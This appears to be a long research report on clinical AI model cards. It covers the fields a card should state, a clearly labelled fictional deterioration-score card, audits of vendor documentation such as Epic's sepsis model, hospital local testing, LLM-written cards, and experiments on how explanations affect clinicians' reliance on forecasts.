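### Outputs

The card should first explain which outcome the model predicts and how the developer decided which past patients had it. In the FDA's sample, a patient has "Disease X" if an ultrasound scan shows a heart wall at least 15 mm thick. An outcome such as "deterioration" is much vaguer. If the developer counted only transfers to intensive care, a very sick patient who never got a bed would count as having stayed well, and the model would partly predict who gets a bed. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues point out that many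 labels in clinical data are indirect, such as billing codes, and ask developers to document the definition, time window and exclusions.

The time horizon is just as important. A 10% risk of cardiac arrest in the next six hours requires immediate action, but the same risk over a whole hospital stay may not. Duke's warning about intensive care was necessary because its model predicted risk over the whole stay.

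The card then has to explain what the number means. The number may be a probability, a rank among patients or, like Epic's sepsis score, an index with no direct meaning. For an index, the card could give the share of past patients in each score range who had the outcome.

The last item is the alert threshold, with the action an alert should prompt and the model's accuracy at that threshold. Developers often report the AUROC instead, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds. Sendak and colleagues write that the AUROC "provides no actionable guidance" to a clinician who has just received an alert. That clinician needs to know how many patients with an alert go on to have the outcome.

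### A fictional card

The card below is fictional. The score, the hospital and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Ward Deterioration Score 2.1, tuned for Northfield Hospital, March 2026 |
| Developer and funding | Northfield Hospital data team; hospital funds |
| Purpose | To prompt a bedside review of adults on general wards |
| Do not use for | Children; patients in intensive care; choosing who gets an intensive care bed; limiting treatment |
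| Outcome | Transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, according to hospital records |
| Timing | One forecast per patient, 24 hours after arrival on the ward, covering the next 48 hours |
| Output | Probability of the outcome, from 0% to 100% |
| Alert | At 12% or more, the nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes |
| Training data | 80,000 adult stays at three hospitals, 2019 to 2023 |
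| Local test | 1,000 Northfield patients, 2025; 50 had the outcome |
| Results at the alert threshold | Sensitivity 80% (95% confidence interval 66% to 90%); specificity 90%; 30% of flagged patients had the outcome |
| Results by age | Sensitivity 83% (25 of 30) at 75 or under; 75% (15 of 20) over 75; too few patients for a firm comparison |
| Known limits | Forecasts may be too low if lactate has not been measured; not tested after surgery |
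| Maintenance | Data team checks accuracy every three months and issues a new card with each update |

| Input | Unit | Time window | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | mmol/L | Latest in past 24 hours | Model assumes 1.2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | mmHg | Lowest in past 6 hours | No forecast |
| Heart rate | beats per minute | Highest in past 6 hours | No forecast |
| Age | years | At admission | No forecast |

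Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged. Neither is what a nurse with an alert needs to know, but the nurse's figure follows from them and from how common the outcome is:

1. The outcome occurs in 5% of the 1,000 patients, which is 50 patients. The other 950 do not have it.
2. With a sensitivity of 80%, the model flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10.
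3. With a specificity of 90%, it correctly leaves 855 of the 950 unflagged and wrongly flags 95.
4. It therefore flags 40 + 95 = 135 patients, of whom 40 have the outcome. That is 40 ÷ 135, or 30%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Did not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A nurse who read only "80% sensitivity, 90% specificity" might expect most alerts to be right, but about seven in ten are false. Of the 865 unflagged patients, 10 (about 1.2%) deteriorate, so the absence of an alert does not mean a patient is safe.

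The 30% applies only where the outcome is about as common as it was in the test. On a ward where 1% of patients deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and only 7% of flagged patients would deteriorate. This strongly supports Sendak and colleagues' demand for a local label. The card would also need different figures if the software produced a new forecast every hour.

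Counts of patients may suit clinicians better than technical measures. The clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information about the model to appear inside the software, in familiar statistical terms such as false positives rather than developers' jargon.

### Cards for committees, regulators and auditors

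The Model Facts label is for clinicians at the bedside, so it has to fit on one page. Other formats are longer because their readers make different decisions.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) designed its model card mainly for hospital committees that have to decide whether to buy a tool and how to supervise it. The group that drafted the card included people from Mayo Clinic, Duke, Microsoft and the imaging company Aidoc. The draft (CHAI, 2024) covers the source attributes and adds items buyers would look for, such as regulatory approval, security accreditation, reimbursement and outside suppliers. It groups test results under usefulness, fairness and safety, and the developer states the goal, interpretation, data and type of test for each result. The coalition's website still describes the card as a draft, but 36 organisations support a public registry of completed cards, according to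 CHAI's *Applied Model Card*.

The completed example is for Aidoc software that flags possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The card reports a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83% in 220 scans. Those percentages are consistent with the software flagging 100 of 104 scans with bleeding and correctly leaving 110 of 116 scans without bleeding unflagged. Nearly half the test scans therefore showed bleeding, and about 94% of the flagged scans were true positives. If only 5% of a hospital's scans showed bleeding, about half of the flagged scans would be false alarms. The card does not give this figure, so a committee would have to calculate it from the hospital's own rate of bleeding.

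The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 suggests a model card as an optional part of the public summary of a manufacturer's application. It lists patients, clinicians, regulators and researchers as readers, but much of the content is what a regulator would check to decide whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell: the approved use, confidence intervals, gaps in the test data, risks and plans for updates. The sample summary that contains the heart-screening card also gives the tool's results as counts. With a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a prevalence of 20%, the tool correctly flags 168 of 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 136, or 0.8 false alerts for each true one. At a prevalence of 5%, there would be almost four false alerts for each true one.

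The guidance also cautions that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. If a tool works badly in one group of patients, it will still work badly for them after users are warned.

The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency was reviewing comments before issuing a final version (MedTech Dive). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

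Laitinen Imanov and colleagues wrote their format, TeMLM, for language models that work with clinical text. Its main readers are auditors, reviewers and technical staff. A card describes the model, a datasheet describes its data, and a provenance file records each step from extracting the notes to releasing the model. The provenance file includes a hash for each version, which is a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A hospital can use the hash to check that the model it received is the one the developer tested.

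The most useful part of the TeMLM card for a clinician is the "clinical boundary", which states who should use the model, at what point in their work, and what checks they must do. For a model that drafts discharge summaries, the required check might be that a doctor reads and signs each one. For models that write text, the card should also include an audit of invented statements, omissions and unsafe summaries, because sensitivity and specificity describe these errors poorly.

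TeMLM also scores documentation for completeness:

completeness = number of required fields filled in ÷ number of required fields

A release should score 1 for completeness. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues recommend also listing any missing fields, since one important omission can matter more than a small drop in the score. But any entry with a version stamp counts as filled in, even if it is uninformative. Aidoc's card lists "None" for known biases, which would count as filled in even though the card elsewhere lists the test patients' race as unavailable. The worked example for TeMLM uses 498,000 synthetic notes and placeholder results, so it shows how to fill in the documentation but provides no evidence that the format makes a clinical model safer.

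### What a card cannot convey about one patient

The fictional card's 30% is an average over all flagged patients. Patients with forecasts of 13% and 80% both trigger the alert, and the average describes neither. A patient's own forecast is more specific, but it is still based on what happened to other patients with similar recorded values.

Results for smaller groups help only while each group has enough patients. Suppose that 100 of the 135 flagged patients had a lactate result and 35 of them deteriorated, while only 5 of the 35 without a result did. Then 35% of alerts would be correct for patients with a lactate result and 14% for patients without one. A nurse would want to know this, but would also want results for patients of the same age, with the same kidney disease and on the same drugs as their own patient. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a test on 1,000 patients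 has fewer than one patient per group on average.

Tripathi, in *Fairness evaluation methods in clinical prediction model*, proposes a partial solution for a model that estimates risk before surgery. The model card comes with a decision tree that shows clinicians the kinds of patient for whom the model predictably performs poorly. A clinician could then find the relevant warning without reading every result, although the warning would still be about a group of patients.

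A card also doesn't include today's measurements. It can document that the model uses a lactate of 1.2 when there is no result, but only the live display can show that the model has done so for the patient in bed 6. Neither will show that a blood pressure reading came from a badly fitted cuff.

The list of inputs shows a clinician what the model leaves out. If a patient with a 4% forecast has suddenly become confused, the nurse can see from the fictional card that confusion is not an input, so the low forecast is no reason to ignore it. The nurse can't learn from the card how much the confusion should raise the estimate, and has to examine the patient to judge that.

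## How complete and accurate is the documentation that hospitals receive?

A model card can omit something a hospital needs, or it can contain a figure that does not hold for that hospital's patients. Anyone with a list of required items can find an omission by reading the card, but finding a wrong figure usually requires testing the model on data from those patients.

### What developers leave out

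Epic supplies a document called a model brief with each of its prediction models. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues examined the March 2021 briefs for Epic's 12 most widely adopted models, including the deterioration and sepsis models. They combined 15 published guidelines on what developers should report into one list of 220 items. Two informatics experts and two clinicians independently checked each brief against the list, and a fifth reviewer settled their disagreements. The median brief included 39% of the items that applied to it, and no brief included more than 47%.

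| Item | Briefs that included it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the outcome | 12 of 12 |
| Intended clinical use | 12 of 12 |
| AUROC | 12 of 12 |
| Handling of missing data | 6 of 12 |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 12 |
| Method of updating or local tuning | 5 of 12 |
| External validation | 4 of 12 |
| Results for subgroups of patients | 4 of 12 |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 |
| Amount of missing data | 1 of 12 |
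| Confidence intervals | 0 of 12 |
| Calibration plot | 0 of 12 |

The 12 briefs described what each model was for, but gave much less evidence of how reliable it was. Without a calibration plot, a doctor can't tell whether to trust a forecast of 20%. At most one brief gave both sensitivity and specificity, which a hospital needs to work out what share of alerts would be correct on its own wards.

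The 39% is a poor measure of the briefs' overall quality, because nobody needs all 220 items and some matter far more than others. The briefs did much better against the Model Facts label, the format Duke designed for clinicians, with a median of 74%. But the reviewers marked generously. For an item on how the developer had tested the model in a new setting, they gave credit for a sentence telling customers to contact a support representative about validation. The table describes the briefs as they were in 2021. After seeing a preprint of the study, Epic added confidence intervals, its method of filling in missing data and more detail about its algorithms.

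European products had similar gaps. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Jana Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation for 14 radiology products on 55 questions, with half marks for partial answers. All 14 had a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The median score was 29%, and scores ranged from 6% to 61%. Information on training data, ethical matters such as consent, and limits on use was most often missing. The scores cover only public documentation, and hospitals that buy a product may receive more.

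In a much larger study, also from 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models of every kind. Card authors filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on that site whose weights anyone can copy. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But many safety sections contained only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe how anyone had tested the model. The number of downloads had practically no relation to how much a card contained, so a hospital can't assume that a popular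 model is well documented.

*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of the public summaries that medical device manufacturers file with the FDA under its most common approval route. Most of the summaries for AI devices lacked details of the study design, the number of patients or their demographics.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known case of a documented performance figure that proved too high in use. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its information sheet gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

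Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUROC of 0.63. They also counted what would have happened if an alert had gone off at a score of 6, which lay within the range Epic recommended:

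| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Of the 843 stays with sepsis that the model flagged, only 183 involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics. A hospital would therefore have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each case its doctors had missed.

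Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It said hospitals have to tune the model before use, and that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. It also said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

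The point about the threshold is weak. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed at least as many cases, and probably more than the 67% it already missed. The threshold also has no effect on the AUROC. Alerts could have benefited the 183 patients, though the study did not test whether they would have led to earlier treatment. Lu and colleagues found a model's coefficients or most influential inputs in only one of the 12 briefs, although customers may have been able to get these details from Epic in other ways.

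### How a true figure becomes false elsewhere

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said his team and Epic had defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised might not be billed for it. In Epic's data, a low score for that patient would count as a success. The Michigan team's criteria were close to those of federal health agencies and included clinical signs of infection and organ failure, so the same low score could count as a miss.

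The timing of the inputs also mattered. Epic dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A patient might have a score of 4 at 8 a.m. At 10 a.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, which raises the score to 9. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon. An evaluator who counts every score before noon would credit the model with two hours' warning, while one who stops at the doctor's order would conclude that the model missed the case. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, because the doctor learns nothing new from an alert at that point.

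A performance figure can also change when the definitions stay the same but the patients differ. Suppose a model scores a septic patient above a patient with a minor illness 95% of the time, but above a patient seriously ill with something else only 65% of the time. The AUROC is the average over all such pairs. At a hospital where 90% of the patients without sepsis have minor illnesses, it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.65, or 0.92. At a referral centre where half of the patients without sepsis are seriously ill, it is 0.80. A developer who tested the model only at the first hospital could accurately report 0.92 on the model card.

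Something like this probably happened with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study of nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. Tuttle and colleagues cite several outside tests in which the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

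Patients can also change within one hospital, and a model card written in 2019 could not have anticipated the changes that COVID-19 brought. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in that first wave needed intensive care or died. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward that is short of staff.

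### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that Epic dropped the billing codes and trained the new model to predict Sepsis-3, the standard research definition. Hospitals could now also retrain the model on data from their own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that range.

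This time the developer's figure was reasonably accurate. The table gives results from the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, with each system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
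| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The model ranked patients best, as measured by AUROC, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but a larger share of its alerts was correct in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A buyer who compared the two on AUROC alone would expect MetroHealth to have the larger share of correct alerts. MetroHealth's AUROC may be high partly because its patients were easier to rank, since half of its encounters lasted less than about five hours.

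The last two rows concern patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic considers its scores unreliable that early. That is a fair way to test the model, but a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" will probably assume the figure covers all its sepsis patients. At Michigan, the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70).

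The second version also did well when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, whereas the first version had done badly on this test. At the four systems, the median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order.

Some of the improvement over the first version may come from the definition of sepsis used in the comparison. Wong and colleagues judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which Epic had trained only the second to predict. Epic had argued that local tuning would help, but how much it contributed is also unclear. All four health systems had tuned the model, but Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 at Boston-area hospitals without tuning it.

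False alarms remain a problem. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but a larger share of the remaining ones would be false.

According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A good result for "the Epic Sepsis Model" is therefore of little use to a nurse who doesn't know which version the hospital runs. In 2021, fewer than half of the briefs that Lu and colleagues examined identified the model version they described.

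### How many hospitals test their models

A hospital can run a local test to check whether a developer's figure holds for its own patients. ONC analysed a 2024 survey in which American hospitals reported what share of their predictive models they had tested on data from their own hospital or health system. The percentages below are for hospitals that used predictive models.

| | Tested at least a few models | Tested all or most models |
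|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 80% | 63% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 82% | 71% |
| Bias, 2023 | 73% | 44% |
| Bias, 2024 | 74% | 57% |

In this survey, bias means that a model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others. The share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed in a year, but those that tested covered more of their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports lower figures for 2023, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, which are close to ONC's figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Comparing that 61% with the 82% for 2024 would wrongly suggest a large improvement.

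Local testing is much less common at hospitals with fewer resources. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figures for bias were 62% and 31%. Hospitals that used the leading record-software vendor also tested more than other hospitals (80% compared with 52% for accuracy).

These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals know their models. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey, and they reported on themselves. About 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. The survey also did not define what counted as a test, so a hospital could answer yes based on a check across its whole health system, which might hide poor results at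 one site.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that in a 2025 survey 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI, such as software that drafts clinical notes. They give no rates of local testing, so the 2024 figures for that remain the latest.

### Cards written by language models

Developers often leave sections blank because documentation takes time, and a language model could do much of the writing. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested this on 48 popular models from Hugging Face, none chosen for clinical use. Their system, MCGenie, fills in a standard model card template using a model's files and any associated research paper. The researchers checked the 48 generated cards and found 26 entirely correct. The typical faulty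 card had one inaccurate section, and most errors were speculation or citations that did not support the text.

A second tool, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card into the template and writes "Not available" where the original has no information. It lost a median of 4.5% of the details per card and put almost everything in the right place. It occasionally invented or misread a detail, mostly in descriptive sections. For a hospital comparing several vendors' documents, this is probably the safer use because the tool is meant to show gaps rather than fill them, but someone should still check the result against the original.

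In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 2,541 models and datasets. Language models wrote each card from the research paper alone, and the researchers compared it with a reference card based on more sources. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. They measured completeness as the share of the reference card's fields that the generated card also filled, whether or not the content was right. A developer who used such a score as a target could therefore improve it by letting the language model guess.

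The research paper was also MCGenie's most valuable source, and hospitals often have no such paper for a vendor's closed model. The generated text differed most from human-written cards in the sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, and these are the sections that could prevent harm on a ward. Duke's warning against using its mortality score to choose intensive care patients began with a question at a planning meeting. A language model with only the mortality model's files would have had to identify the danger without that question. Stronger language models may be able to do this, but they can't supply the results of a validation that nobody has done.

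### Whether cards serve the people who deploy a model

Chae and colleagues argue that even a complete model card, in its current form, would not meet the needs of people who build on someone else's model. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of an older one, and the new model can reproduce the older one's behaviour, such as which questions it refuses to answer. Cards rarely disclose these earlier models in a standard form. Without that information, a hospital that adapts an open model to summarise patients' notes can't tell where an odd omission comes from, or whether another of its tools has the same fault. Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that covers the earlier models, the training that shaped the new model's behaviour, and the conditions under which its safeguards fail. They also want usage rules and licences that bind the people who reuse a model.

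In the 2025 survey, 29% of hospitals using generative AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for instance by writing instructions for them. The original developer's model card can't describe how a model behaves after such changes, so the hospital would have to test the adapted model and write its own card.

When the plan to abolish the 31 source attributes was still a proposal, Michael Craige, the founder of Precoh, argued against it in The Regulatory Review. The government had justified the plan partly by saying that the attributes had not been proven clinically useful. Craige replied that they were mainly for the hospital staff who buy, compare and audit models, and that without a common minimum each hospital would have to work out its own questions for every vendor. He would keep the attributes and require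 developers to publish them in machine-readable form, with a version number, so that hospitals could check them continuously.

That would help a hospital notice that a vendor had changed a model or let a scheduled check lapse. It would not have exposed the problem at Michigan. Software could have read the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers needed data from 38,455 hospital stays to find that it was wrong for their patients.

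## Do these displays improve clinicians' understanding and acceptance of forecasts?

Clinicians may like a display, learn something true about the model from it, or shift their judgments toward the model's output because of it. One of these outcomes often occurs without the others. Researchers have asked clinicians many times what they like and have fairly often measured how far their judgments shift, but they have seldom tested what clinicians learn.

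### Ordering blood before surgery

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians judged written cases that involved prescribing blood products before an operation. They made a decision, saw a decision-support system's output, and then decided again. One display showed only the result, another added SHAP values, and the third added SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Each clinician used all three displays in varying order, with six cases per display.

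| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice: 11 faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice: 9 fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice: 43 residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust, all clinicians (maximum 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (maximum 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (maximum 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

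Across all 63 clinicians, the average weight of advice (how far a person moves toward the system's output, as a fraction of the initial distance) rose from about 0.5 with the result alone to about 0.6 with SHAP, and to a little over 0.7 when a clinical explanation was also added. Faculty, the most senior group, gave the result alone the least weight and increased that weight the most when explanations were added. Fellows, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, already gave the result alone a weight of 0.61, and their increase could easily be due to chance because there were only nine of them. With both explanations, the three groups gave the output almost equal weight.

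Trust and reliance did not always rise together. In surgical departments, the average trust score rose from 25 to 31, much as it did elsewhere, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance. In emergency departments, the weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. A hospital that had asked its surgeons only about trust would have expected their decisions to change much more than they did.

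No clinicians received the clinical explanation without the SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether they needed the SHAP values. It also can't separate the effect of explaining the model from the effect of giving a medical argument for the recommendation. A good clinical reason for ordering more blood may convince a surgeon without teaching them anything about how the model works.

The experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which depends on whether the system's advice was correct. A clinician who fully adopted a bad recommendation would score 1 for weight of advice. The experiment is good evidence that a clinical explanation makes advice more persuasive, but it provides no evidence that the final blood orders were better.

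### Earlier experiments disagree about reliance

In 2020, William Diprose and colleagues surveyed physicians about a hypothetical machine-learning risk calculator. The physicians preferred outputs that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not change what they intended to do for the patient. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites the same survey as also finding that physicians who understood the logic behind a prediction, and felt able to explain it, tended to trust it more. But the physicians rated their own understanding, so a physician who confidently misread the explanation would count as having understood it.

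In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) measured behaviour by having 28 participants, including 20 nurses and five doctors, estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future, then estimate it again after seeing a model's prediction. Each participant did this for one patient with the prediction alone and for another with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted in colour the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and listed missing ones that would have changed it.

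The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. A nurse who started at 40% would typically have stayed there without the explanation and moved to about 59% with it. Neither stated trust nor confidence in the revised estimate differed between the displays. Most participants were dissatisfied with the explanation, even though it had influenced their estimates. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found it "a lengthy and arduous process".

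The study's design limits what readers can conclude from the 0.31. The model gave only a yes or no, which the researchers treated as 100% or 0%, and they chose only patients for whom it had correctly predicted a heart attack. Any move towards the advice was therefore a move towards the right answer, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance. The formula also ignored direction, so it would have counted a participant who moved away from the advice as influenced by it.

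In one experiment with intensive care doctors, adding explanations to an AI system's dose recommendations had no measurable effect on what the doctors prescribed. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, in which 86 doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor judged 16 cases. In some cases they had no advice, and in others they saw other doctors' prescriptions, a dose recommended by the AI system, or an AI recommendation with a chart of the inputs that mattered most.

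The AI's recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with the doses of doctors who saw the same patient without advice. With an explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The explanation made no difference to the shift in vasopressor dose. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. Years of experience and attitudes to AI were also poor predictors of who would follow the AI's advice.

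Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the chart had no effect. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion. The chart was also very simple, and some doctors commented that the factors in it made no physiological sense. The doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without the chart, so they may not have studied it much.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help only when the bare advice has little influence. This pattern fits Panigutti's participants, who mostly ignored the bare prediction, and the faculty in the blood experiment, who gave it the least weight. But the physicians in Laxar and colleagues' Vienna experiment also gave advice a fairly low weight, and explanations made almost no difference to them. The experiments used different tasks, professions and explanations, and nobody has varied these one at a time, so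 a hospital can't use the results to predict whether an explanation will make its own staff follow a forecast more closely.

### Family doctors and a cancer calculator

QCancer is a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of having an undiagnosed cancer from their symptoms, age and medical history. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) tested its influence on 157 British general practitioners (GPs). Each GP read 20 fictional cases with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each case, they estimated the risk, saw the calculator's figure and could then revise their own.

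The average weight of advice was 0.54, which is high for experiments of this kind, but only 12% of the revised estimates were near the midpoint between the GP's first estimate and the calculator's figure. GPs kept their first estimate in 29% of cases and adopted the calculator's figure exactly in 27%. Those who had been more certain of their first estimate changed it less.

Half the GPs had first read a short description of the calculator, similar to what a model card would contain. It explained the calculator's purpose and said that the developers had used the records of 2.5 million patients and that the calculator distinguished patients with cancer from those without it about 90% of the time. In the main analysis, these GPs moved only 0.4 percentage points further towards the calculator than the others (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9). A simpler analysis gave 1.4 points, so the description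 may have had a small effect, but not a large one.

The GPs' estimates changed much more than their decisions did. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, analysed what the same GPs said about referring each patient to a specialist. Their inclination to refer changed in 26% of cases, but they reversed their decision in only 3%. British guidelines recommend referral once the risk of cancer reaches 3%, so a GP who lowers an estimate from 40% to 20% should still refer the patient. The changes that GPs did make brought their decisions closer to the guidelines.

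That improvement came from the calculator's number alone, with no explanation of how it was calculated for that patient. In a follow-up experiment, Pálfi's team added a bar chart showing how much each symptom and risk factor had contributed to the number. The chart did not increase the GPs' trust in the calculator or their use of it, according to *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers suspected that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand.

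### What people can correctly state about an explanation

Rago and colleagues followed up this suspicion with one of the few direct tests of comprehension. They showed 69 medical students and 94 members of the public QCancer forecasts for fictional patients with possible stomach or gullet cancer. Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used Occlusion-1, the one-change-at-a-time calculation with a healthy 40-year-old's values as the replacements. Participants saw the Occlusion-1 results either as a chart or as a list of sentences.

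One fictional patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk at 31.9%. In the list, difficulty swallowing had "increased this risk by 30.793%", age by 28.743% and indigestion by 22.111%, with smaller figures for smoking, appetite and weight. The six figures add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her risk, because one-at-a-time effects count each interaction between factors more than once.

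The phrase "increased by 30.793%" is also ambiguous. It refers to a difference in percentage points, so without the swallowing problem her risk would be about 1%. A reader could take it as a relative increase and conclude that her risk would be about 24%.

After each explanation, participants named the most important factor. They then tried to identify which of four descriptions correctly stated what the percentages meant. Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time.

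| | Medical students | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description of SHAP percentages | about 24% | about 32% |
| Correct description of Occlusion-1 percentages | about 39% | about 24% |
| Own understanding of SHAP chart (0 to 10) | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Own understanding of Occlusion-1 chart (0 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Own understanding of Occlusion-1 text (0 to 10) | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and its advantage over SHAP could have been due to chance. Yet 86% of the students correctly named the most important factor in at least three of their four cases. They could find the longest bar but mostly could not identify what its length measured, and they still rated their understanding above 6 out of 10.

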